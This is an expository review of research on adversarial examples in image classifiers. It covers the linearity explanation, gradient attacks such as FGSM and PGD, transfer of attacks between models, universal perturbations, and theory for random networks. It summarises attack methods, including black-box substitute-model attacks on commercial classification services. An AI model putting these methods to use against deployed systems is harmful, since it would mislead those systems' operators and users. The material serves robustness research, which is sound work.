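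In almost every ImageNet case at this noise level, either all hundred noisy copies kept their label or all of them changed, which does not fit a single flat boundary. Noise is as likely to push an adversarial image deeper into the wrong region as to push it out, so with a flat boundary at least half of the copies should stay on the wrong side. Where all the copies changed label, the region must have been narrow or strongly curved. Averages over 125 images hide this variety, and some adversarial images may well have been in something like a pocket.

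Tabacof and Valle had another reason to doubt that linearity was the whole cause. Logistic regression seemed no more vulnerable than the convolutional network on the same MNIST digits, even though it is more linear. This counts against a simple rule that more linear models are easier to fool. OverFeat, a strong network on a harder task, seemed more vulnerable than either, but that comparison changes both the data and the network, so it can't separate their effects.

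### Averaging and agreement between models

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether averaging removes the quirks of single networks by training an ensemble of twelve maxout networks on MNIST, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training images. With $\epsilon=0.25$, the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the FGSM examples made against it as a whole, about the same error rate as for a single network.

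Attacking only one of the twelve networks was more telling. The ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the resulting examples, although the attack had used no information about the other eleven. This rules out the idea that the errors come mainly from the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. It doesn't rule out overfitting, because all twelve networks learned from the same digits.

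Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights should change little from one training sample to another, because learning generalizes. If so, different models should make the same mistakes, even assigning the same wrong digit.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested adversarial examples made for a maxout network on two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is a useful nonlinear control because its units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored center.

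| Agreement with the maxout network's wrong label | Softmax | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| On all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only on examples that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that, of the examples the maxout network misclassified, the softmax classifier also misclassified about 65% and the RBF network about 30%. When the linear softmax classifier was wrong, it usually chose the same wrong digit as the deep maxout network.

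Classifiers make some errors more often than others. Of the noise images that the maxout network confidently accepted as digits, it classified 45.3% as fives and none as eights. Two models can therefore agree more often than the 11% expected if errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, even without a shared linear component. This makes the 30-point gap between the softmax classifier and the RBF network better evidence for such a component than the 84.6% agreement alone. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behavior is a major cause of the shared errors, but acknowledge that it doesn't explain all of them.

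The RBF network, which is less linear, still had an error rate of 55.4% under FGSM, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. This counts as resistance only if low-confidence errors are acceptable. RBF networks also generalize poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with similar units, every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high training error.

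### Measuring how linear a network is

All of these tests use the success of attacks or the pattern of mistakes as evidence of linearity, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured it directly.

A network built from ReLU units computes an exactly linear function, plus a constant, as long as no unit switches on or off. Along a straight line between two images, the points where units switch divide the line into pieces, and the network computes one such function on each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm, ExactLine, finds all of these points. It locates where an input to the first ReLU layer crosses zero, then repeats this for each resulting piece at the next layer.

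One test counted the linear pieces crossed by lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network labeled differently. If the network were exactly linear over that distance, each line would stay within one piece. The lines crossed many pieces, and usually more than lines of equal length in random directions. For normally trained networks, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10, but about a quarter of the MNIST lines had a ratio of 0.99 or less.

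Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation. They also recognized that the assumption, stated this way, is stronger than it needs to be, because a network with many pieces can still be nearly linear if the pieces have similar slopes. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on every piece along the way. The average difference was more than 250%, which suggests that the linear approximation describes the function poorly over that distance.

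This second measurement is the more serious one, but images whose starting gradient is tiny can dominate its average of relative differences. The average also mixes changes of direction with changes of length. A gradient that triples in length and keeps its direction counts as a 200% difference, even though the tripling makes the one-step attack more effective.

The result contradicts the claim that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear piece, and it casts doubt on whether a linear approximation can predict how far a network's scores will move. But researchers observed directly, without assuming exact linearity, that the errors fill broad regions and that one gradient step finds them with little computation, so both findings still hold. Every FGSM image that Sotoudeh and Thakur used to measure the curvature had fooled the network.

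### Nearly linear at the distance that matters?

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) distinguishes three scales of distance from an image. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, it is highly nonlinear. The mesoscopic scale lies between them and is the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that adversarial examples lie outside the microscopic scale, but networks could still be *almost* linear at the mesoscopic scale.

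Melamed and colleagues moved test images in 100 small steps towards the limit of the perturbation budget and tracked the change in the gradient. They used one network for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one for ImageNet. The gradient hardly changed in random directions and changed more in adversarial ones, as small deviations accumulated. But in their examples the scores stayed close to the linear approximation even in adversarial directions.

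They also used near-linearity to predict which wrong labels their attack should aim for. The attack divides the gap between two labels' scores by the rate at which the gradient can close it, as one would for a linear classifier. Guided by this estimate, it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack, the leading attack suite, succeeded, and on a few others. On ImageNet, it took about a fifth of AutoAttack's time.

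But these networks had all been trained to resist attacks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had found that such training can leave a network with up to five times fewer linear pieces. The measurements therefore can't be applied to ordinary networks. Melamed and colleagues themselves note that multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM on standard classifiers, which means those classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale.

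Plots of the decision boundary are slightly more favorable to the linear explanation. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots for a CIFAR-10 network, with the gradient direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. Within the perturbation budget, the boundary looks approximately straight. But each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice, and the boundary can be straight even if the scores on either side of it don't change linearly.

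*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that networks with random weights, fixed depth and wide enough layers have adversarial examples. For any given input, a short step along the gradient very probably reverses the sign of the output. Relative to the length of the input, the step needs to be no longer than a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a ball large enough to contain the adversarial example, even though units switch on and off within it, so the network is nearly linear there. These networks are untrained, so overfitting can't be the reason for their adversarial examples. The paper leaves open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

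A related paper, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), proves that a gradient-step attack also works with other kinds of units. It also points out that some competing theories use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to show why errors lie close to most inputs, but don't explain why a method as simple as FGSM can find them. Approximate linearity offers an explanation for this.

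### Straight is not the same as steep

Researchers who trained networks on FGSM examples as a defense accidentally produced some that stopped being locally linear and became more vulnerable. If linearity were what makes networks vulnerable, these networks should have become safer. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes runs in which accuracy suddenly fell to 0% under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps within the budget. The paper calls this "catastrophic overfitting". The name is confusing because the network overfits to one method of attack, and accuracy collapses even on altered versions of the training images.

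*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked such a run. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD collapsed, a gap opened between the losses under FGSM and PGD, and the network's local linearity dropped sharply. The network had become so curved that a single long step no longer found the errors that several short steps could reach. The same failure occurred in a network with just one convolutional layer. Setting one of its filters to zero raised the agreement between nearby gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse.

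So a network can be extremely vulnerable without being locally linear. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that preventing the collapse under stronger attacks requires additional training penalties, which often push the network to be *more* linear around each image. That remedy is even harder to reconcile with the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear".

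The 2014 formula may resolve this apparent contradiction. For a linear score with gradient $g$, the largest change within the budget is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which depends on the steepness of the score summed over all pixels. A linear score can still be safe if its slope is small compared with the correct label's lead. Linearity makes a steep network's errors easy to find in one step, but in a network with a gentle slope it ensures that there is no steeper region nearby.

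It therefore remains plausible that ordinary networks respond too strongly to too many pixels at once, and that their gradients stay informative for long enough to reveal this. This is a narrower claim than that linearity is the primary cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle be flat around every training image and still assign different labels to different images.

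## Experiments on transfer between models

If two separately trained networks mislabel the same altered image, the cause is unlikely to be a flaw peculiar to one of them. In 2013, adversarial examples made for one network fooled another trained on a different half of MNIST, but that test covered only three small networks and one collection of digits. Later researchers tested transfer with other kinds of model, with photographs, and with online services whose internals they could not see.

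### Measuring transfer

An attacker makes adversarial examples on a source model and tries them on a target model. The transfer rate is the share of examples that fool the target, out of those that fooled the source. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also leave out every image that either model gets wrong before the alteration. With $f$ for the source, $f'$ for the target, $y$ for the correct label and $x^*$ for the altered image, the rate is

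$$\frac{\#\{x:\ f(x)=f'(x)=y,\ f(x^*)\neq y,\ f'(x^*)\neq y\}}{\#\{x:\ f(x)=f'(x)=y,\ f(x^*)\neq y\}}.$$

Many studies use a simpler measure, the share of all altered images that the target mislabels, which can mislead. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report such rates for thirteen models in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks. One model had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains. It mislabeled between 39% and 50% of the images under every gradient-based attack in the benchmark, weak or strong. Because the rate hardly depended on the attack, most of these errors are probably ones the model would have made without an attack.

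Transfer experiments need a control with random noise, even if they leave out the images that a model already gets wrong. If noise of the same size causes as many errors on the target model, the attack on the source model contributed nothing. Only errors beyond those caused by noise are evidence that the two models share a weakness.

Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because the target model has to give the wrong label the attacker chose. With a thousand labels, this is far less likely to happen by chance than just any wrong label.

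### Other training samples and other kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the disjoint-sample test of 2013. They split 50,000 MNIST training images into five non-overlapping subsets of 10,000 and trained one model on each subset with each of five techniques. For each of the 25 models, they made adversarial versions of the 10,000 test images and tested them on the other four models trained with the same technique.

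For logistic regression, more than 94% of the adversarial examples made for one model fooled another trained on a different subset of the data. For deep networks, the lowest rate between any two subsets was 49%. The high rate for logistic regression is consistent with the 2014 argument that a linear classifier's weights should change little when it is trained on a different subset. Transfer was weaker for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give a new image the label of the most similar training image.

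The changes in this experiment were large. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.3 for logistic regression and the deep networks, and the study reports no error rate for random noise of that size. This is probably not a serious gap for the deep networks, because a classifier tested in 2013 still classified about half of the digits correctly under much stronger noise. So the result is good evidence that the errors do not come from the quirks of one training sample, although all five subsets come from the same collection of digits.

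Papernot and colleagues also tested transfer between techniques, this time with every model trained on all 50,000 images. A support vector machine mislabeled 91% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree mislabeled 87%. Depending on which model the examples were made for, the decision tree's error rate ranged from 47% to 89%, and the deep network's from 0.8% to 38%. A vote among the five models didn't help much, since it still mislabeled up to 44% of the examples.

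The missing noise test matters more for the decision tree. A tree classifies a digit by comparing single pixels with thresholds, one after another, so changing every pixel by 0.25 could easily send the digit down a wrong branch, whatever the direction of the changes. Some of the tree's errors may therefore have little to do with a weakness it shares with the source model. Transfer from decision trees to other models is also hard to judge, because the changes made for trees were only about a tenth as large in total as the others and so had less chance of fooling another model.

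### Attacks through queries alone

An attacker who can only submit inputs to a classifier needs a source model, and Papernot and colleagues showed how to build one. They queried the target for the labels of 100 digits and trained a substitute on the results. They then made a copy of each digit, shifting its pixels in the direction that most changed the substitute's output for that label, and had the target label the copies too. They retrained the substitute on the enlarged set and repeated the process. Each round doubles the set, so three rounds take 800 queries in total.

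They tried this on machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, which automatically trained a classifier on data a customer uploaded. FGSM examples made on a logistic-regression substitute, again with a budget of 0.3, fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time. Without an attack, both classifiers were about 92% accurate.

Papernot and colleagues had uploaded MNIST to commercial software that trained the models, so these were not products that anyone relied on. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also used logistic regression, which the researchers had found in their own experiments to be one of the easiest kinds of model to fool.

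The substitute was trained on the target's outputs, which made it a rough copy, so one would expect it to share some of the target's weaknesses. The experiment is strong evidence that attackers don't need access to a model's weights, but weaker evidence that independently trained models make the same errors.

### Photographs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved the test to ImageNet and included the noise comparison. They used five networks: three ResNets with different numbers of layers, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. They selected 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly. The table gives error rates on networks that were not used to make the altered images. Distortion is measured as before, but in grey levels out of 255.

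| Change to the photographs | Distortion | Any wrong label | The attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24 | 14–33% | 0% |
| Made on one network, untargeted | 23–24 | 61–95% | – |
| Made on one network, untargeted, very small | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% | – |
| Made on one network, targeted | 23–24 | – | 0–4% |
| Made on four networks, untargeted | 17–18 | 94–100% | – |
| Made on four networks, targeted | 30–31 | – | 11–46% |

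Untargeted examples clearly transfer. They caused an average error rate of about 80% on another network, compared with about 23% for noise of the same size. But the distortion was more than ten times what the 2013 attack needed to fool AlexNet, and anyone comparing the original and altered pictures would notice it.

With very small changes, the average error on another network falls to about 8%. Liu and colleagues rightly concluded that such examples do not transfer well, but they still cause far more errors than random noise. Noise with a distortion of about 5, at least three times as large as these changes, caused errors on fewer than 2% of images on average. The 2013 experiments showed the same pattern on digits.

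Targeted transfer from one network almost never worked. Raising the distortion to 31 made no real difference, and the highest rate was 5%. Attacking several networks at once helped. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that four of the networks gave to the chosen wrong label, searched for a perturbation that raised this average, and tried the result on the fifth network. A weakness found in only one network affects just a quarter of the average, so exploiting weaknesses that all four share can raise it more.

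Part of what transfers may well be specific to a family of designs. The fifth network gave the attacker's label for 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, with the other two ResNets among the four sources. The rate was 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was just one network of each other design. In the untargeted tests from a single source, the ResNets did not have a consistent advantage over the others.

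Liu and colleagues also sent altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling company. They knew neither its model nor its training data, made no queries to build a substitute, and faced a set of labels different from ImageNet's. They judged, subjectively, that Clarifai labeled all 100 original photographs correctly. It gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks. For 18% of the four-network examples, its labels were close to the attacker's chosen label. A bird-related label where the attacker wanted a bird is hard to explain by image degradation alone, so the 18% is more persuasive than the higher figures, for which there was no noise test.

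### One perturbation for many images

The attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the perturbation, and scales or clips the result to keep it within the size limit. It goes through the set several times, until enough labels have changed.

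"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested six networks. For each, it computed a single perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 10 grey levels, and added it to 50,000 other photographs. This changed between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on the network. The rates on the original 10,000 photographs were almost identical, so the perturbations had not merely fitted those images. For GoogLeNet, 500 photographs were enough to find a perturbation that changed more than 30% of the labels on new photographs, even though those 500 covered at most half of ImageNet's thousand categories.

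A perturbation that works on thousands of unrelated photographs cannot depend on something odd about one of them or about the space right next to it. This makes the pocket explanation even less plausible for these errors, because it would require a pocket at the same distance and in the same direction from most photographs.

The perturbations also worked on other networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, and the rate across all pairs ranged from 39% to 74%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested random vectors only on CaffeNet, where a random vector with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels and a universal perturbation of the same norm changed 85%. This isn't an exact baseline for the transfer rates, because a max-norm limit of 10 allows an L2 norm of up to about 3,900 for a standard colour image. Still, the gap is large enough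 that random noise is unlikely to explain the transfer.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" investigated why one perturbation can work on so many images by finding the shortest route across the decision boundary from each of many photographs. Most of these routes lay close to a small subspace, meaning they were approximately combinations of a few basic directions. If they had pointed in unrelated directions, no single perturbation could have done much better than a random one. A random combination of the 100 most important directions changed the labels of 38% of photographs not used to find those directions, almost four times as many as a random vector from the whole input space.

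### What the models share

Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' weaknesses by counting directions. For each image, they looked for as many perturbations as possible that were orthogonal (at right angles to one another) and that all raised the loss by a required amount. The count has a simple upper limit if the loss is approximately linear. Suppose each direction must achieve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what a step of equal length along the gradient would achieve. The squares of these fractions can add up to at most 1 when the directions are orthogonal, so $k\alpha^2\le 1$. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this limit can be reached, which gives

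$$k=\min\{\lfloor 1/\alpha^2\rfloor,\ d\}$$

directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. If a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to cause an error, there are 25 such directions.

| Networks for MNIST | Directions that fool the source | Of these, fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
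| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The last two columns show results for random perturbations drawn from the space that the directions span. Most of these perturbations fool both networks, so the errors fill a connected region with many dimensions, as the linear explanation predicted. The two fully connected networks share over half of the directions. The convolutional networks, which are closer to what people use for photographs, share far fewer.

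The number 25 depends on the perturbation budget as well as on the networks. The budget here is an L2 norm of 5, about three times the size of the 2013 perturbations on MNIST. By the formula, doubling the budget would halve the required fraction and so quadruple the number of directions, as long as the linear approximation held.

A second measurement explains why larger perturbations transfer so much better. Tramèr and colleagues moved digits in a fixed direction and recorded the distance at which each model changed its label. For fully connected networks in adversarial directions, the source changed its label after an average distance of 1.64, and the distance for a second network differed by only 0.32. An attacker who goes about a fifth past the source's boundary will therefore often cross the target's boundary too. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the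 direction of a real digit from another class. This held for most pairs of models, though not when the source was a support vector machine.

Liu and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. When they plotted the five networks' boundaries around one photograph, on a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient, the boundaries lined up well. But the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, which the researchers took as evidence against the 2014 explanation that examples transfer because perturbations align with weights that different models have in common.

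Gradients that are "almost at right angles" can still be partly aligned. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so a cosine of 0.03 would be ten times the chance level despite being close to zero. The result does rule out the idea that every ImageNet network has nearly the same gradient. It fits better with networks that share some directions but have many more of their own.

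Tramèr and colleagues also made adversarial digits without using any model. They shifted every 3 in MNIST towards the average 7, and every 7 towards the average 3, by an L2 norm of 4. The correct digit remained obvious, although a faint trace of the other one appeared in some images. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The first two did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Since the perturbation came from the data alone, it could not reflect the quirks of a trained network, so at least some shared errors must come from the way different models respond to the same regularities in the data.

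### When transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues built a task showing that two accurate but vulnerable models do not always share adversarial examples. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of two pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them at a rate above 60%.

They then marked two pixels in the center of every image and allowed pixels to have negative values. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Their product identified the digit perfectly, but a weighted sum can't use it. The linear classifier kept using the shape of the digit, while the quadratic one used the mark. An attacker could still fool either with a small change, but the change that worked on one had no effect on the other, and fooling both required adding the two changes.

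So two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without the examples transferring between them. In this task, at least, transfer depends on whether the models learned to use the same patterns. The mark is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real data set works this way.

Some failures to transfer have a more local cause. In the plane that Liu and colleagues plotted, VGG-16 alone had a small hole of wrong answers close to the photograph, inside the region where it was otherwise correct. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change could end in such a hole and produce an example that fools only VGG-16. The hole closely resembles the pockets in the 2013 explanation. It is only one hole near one photograph, but it suggests that pockets may exist alongside the broad shared regions. Researchers have since deliberately made adversarial examples that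 don't transfer.

A low transfer rate may also simply mean that the attack was poor. Wang and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on other networks. The table shows error rates for five attacks. The vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, a very different design from the convolutional ResNet.

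| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Repeating small steps doubles the success rate on the source model but lowers it on the other networks. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the source model, which is different from overfitting to training data. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, which makes the search less sensitive to small irregularities in the source model. MEF looks for perturbations that still work when slightly changed, and OPS searches over many random transformations and disturbances of the image.

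With the same source model, photographs and budget, the error rate on the vision transformer ranges from 7.5% under the weakest attack to 90.6% under the strongest. Added noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget but causes an error rate of only 11.9%. The early finding that networks of different designs share few adversarial examples was therefore partly due to the attacks used at the time. Progress has been less steady than one might expect from the number of papers. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks transfer less well than older ones left out of the original comparisons.

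The choice of source model also affects transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples on four network designs, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. They then tested the examples on eight larger designs, also in both versions. The table gives the target models' accuracy on 2,000 altered ImageNet photographs.

| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Normally trained targets |
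|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Normally trained | 48.09% | 32.88% |

These figures include photographs that a target would have mislabeled without an attack. Adversarially trained models usually make more such errors, so comparing the two columns is risky. Comparisons within a column are fair because the targets and original photographs are the same. Examples from adversarially trained sources caused more errors in both columns, but the difference is 35 points for adversarially trained targets and only 6 for normally trained ones.

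Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features, which then become a shared weakness. The large difference in the first column is consistent with this, but also with the idea that an ordinary network's adversarial examples combine patterns that other models use with irregularities specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes many of these irregularities.

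### Common data and common ancestry

These experiments show that the adversarial examples that transfer are not a quirk of one trained network. They are weaker evidence against overfitting to a particular training sample, because most of them never changed the sample. The networks in the studies by Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Wang and Awad and their colleagues all classify ImageNet photographs and typically learned from the same training images, so overfitting to those images could still explain the transfer. The evidence against overfitting comes mainly from the experiments on disjoint subsets of MNIST. The transfer to Clarifai adds some support, but Liu and colleagues didn't know its training data, which may have overlapped with ImageNet.

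A pattern peculiar to MNIST would be in every subset, as it would have been in the two halves used in 2013. Learning it wouldn't be overfitting in the usual sense, since the pattern would also hold in the test set, but it might not hold for pictures from elsewhere.

Networks can also share an origin, because developers often take a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset (pretraining) and adapt it to their own task. Two products built from the same network may inherit the same responses to small changes, even if their purposes and final training data differ. Transfer between them would be useful to an attacker, but it would be poor evidence that independently trained networks arrive at the same errors. Transfer also varies by type of system. Attacks on models that take both images and text have often transferred only weakly between models.

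## Theory and controlled tests of the role of overfitting

The transfer experiments suggest that overfitting isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show how much it contributes. To find out, some researchers studied networks with random weights, which can't have overfitted because they haven't been trained. Others deliberately made models overfit on tasks simple enough that a robust classifier is known to exist.

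### Networks that have never been trained

Even before training, when its weights are random, a network gives every image a label. The theorems in this area concern networks with a single output, whose sign decides between two classes. Neither label is correct for an untrained network, so an adversarial example here is a nearby input that gets the other label.

A random linear classifier shows why adversarial examples exist. Suppose its weight vector $w$ has length 1 and points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, $w$ is almost perpendicular to any given image $x$, so the score $w\cdot x$ is typically only about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Moving the image along $w$ changes the score by the distance moved, so a step of roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reverse the score's sign and change the predicted class. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, that step is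 about 1/388 of the image's length $\|x\|$.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that deeper networks behave in the same way. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any choice of random weights, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. The proof shows that the output at $x$ is small, as in the linear case, and that the slope stays above a fixed minimum everywhere within a small ball around $x$, even though some units switch off along the way. Following the gradient must therefore take the output through zero. This argument doesn't require the function to be nearly linear.

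Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the condition that layers get narrower, though only for networks with one hidden layer. They also replaced the long walk with a single step. For an input of length $\sqrt{d}$, the score and the slope are both of order 1. With smooth units, the slope changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of constant length crosses the boundary before the slope changes noticeably. ReLU units need a separate proof because their slope jumps. In simulations with 10,000 random inputs, one step reversed the score's sign every time once the input and the hidden layer each had more than about 50 values. Networks with up to six hidden layers showed the same pattern at larger sizes.

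For random ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues could also have perturbed the input in a direction that depends only on the network's weights. Such a network therefore has a universal perturbation like those researchers found for trained ImageNet networks.

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which the theory was late to cover. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that one gradient step of constant length reverses the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 95%. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, this distance is again of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. A 2025 result had shown only that adversarial examples exist in such networks, at a greater distance, and gave no method for finding them. The 2026 theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a number of channels (values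 per image position) that doesn't grow much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions. The last assumption allows smooth variants of the ReLU but excludes the ReLU itself, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it.

These networks have not been fitted to any data, so overfitting is not necessary for adversarial examples to exist. Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these cases the interesting ones, since people can classify the images without being fooled.

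### What a few errors in noise imply

The theorems on random weights have little bearing on trained networks, but a geometric argument applies to both random and trained networks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that classifiers mislabel some images with random noise added.

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $D$. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number, also with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this number exceeds $D$. If $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then

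$$\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$.

For $\mu=1\%$ and $\sigma=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33 and $D$ is 0.23. $D$ does not depend on the number of pixels, but the typical length of the noise, about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, grows with it. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a typical noise vector has length 39, so the nearest error is about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by less than a sixth of a grey level. In three dimensions, by contrast, the typical noise vector has length 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary.

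The same formula shows how little an attacker loses when a model gets better at handling noise.

| Error rate in noise with $\sigma=0.1$ | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance from an image to the nearest error. A model can therefore misclassify almost no images under random noise and still have errors very close to them.

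Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ caused the network to label 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found a different wrong label at 0.024, so the nearest error of any kind can be much closer than the distance predicted for one wrong label.

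Another part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary achieves exactly this distance, and no other shape gives a larger one. With a 1% error rate and $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of the noisy photographs are therefore within 0.23 of an error for any classifier, however it was trained. The guarantee covers only the noisy copies, not the clean photograph.

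Ford and colleagues explain why errors lie so close to images without assuming strange pockets near every image, but they don't explain why the errors in noise occur in the first place. If overfitting causes those errors, it also causes the adversarial examples that come with them.

### Where the theory fits real images badly

Random weights can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The gradients of two networks with independent random weights point in unrelated directions, so a perturbation made for one should barely affect the other. Trained networks do share some of their adversarial examples, so this overlap must come from what they have learned. The theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before it learns anything, but a trained network's errors may have other causes.

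Depth is another mismatch between the theory and trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues' bound on the perturbation grows rapidly with each added layer. They also show that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the size of the input, a random network computes a practically constant function and has no adversarial examples, although trained networks with many layers do have them. The convolutional theorem has a similar problem with width, since its conditions appear to exclude the increase from three colour channels to dozens in the first layer of a typical image network.

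Daniely and Schacham also tested their idea on trained networks, which had two to eight layers and learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits. They first rescaled each image to length 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equals 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That is the right order of magnitude, but one small dataset isn't enough to test whether the distance shrinks with $\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem requires.

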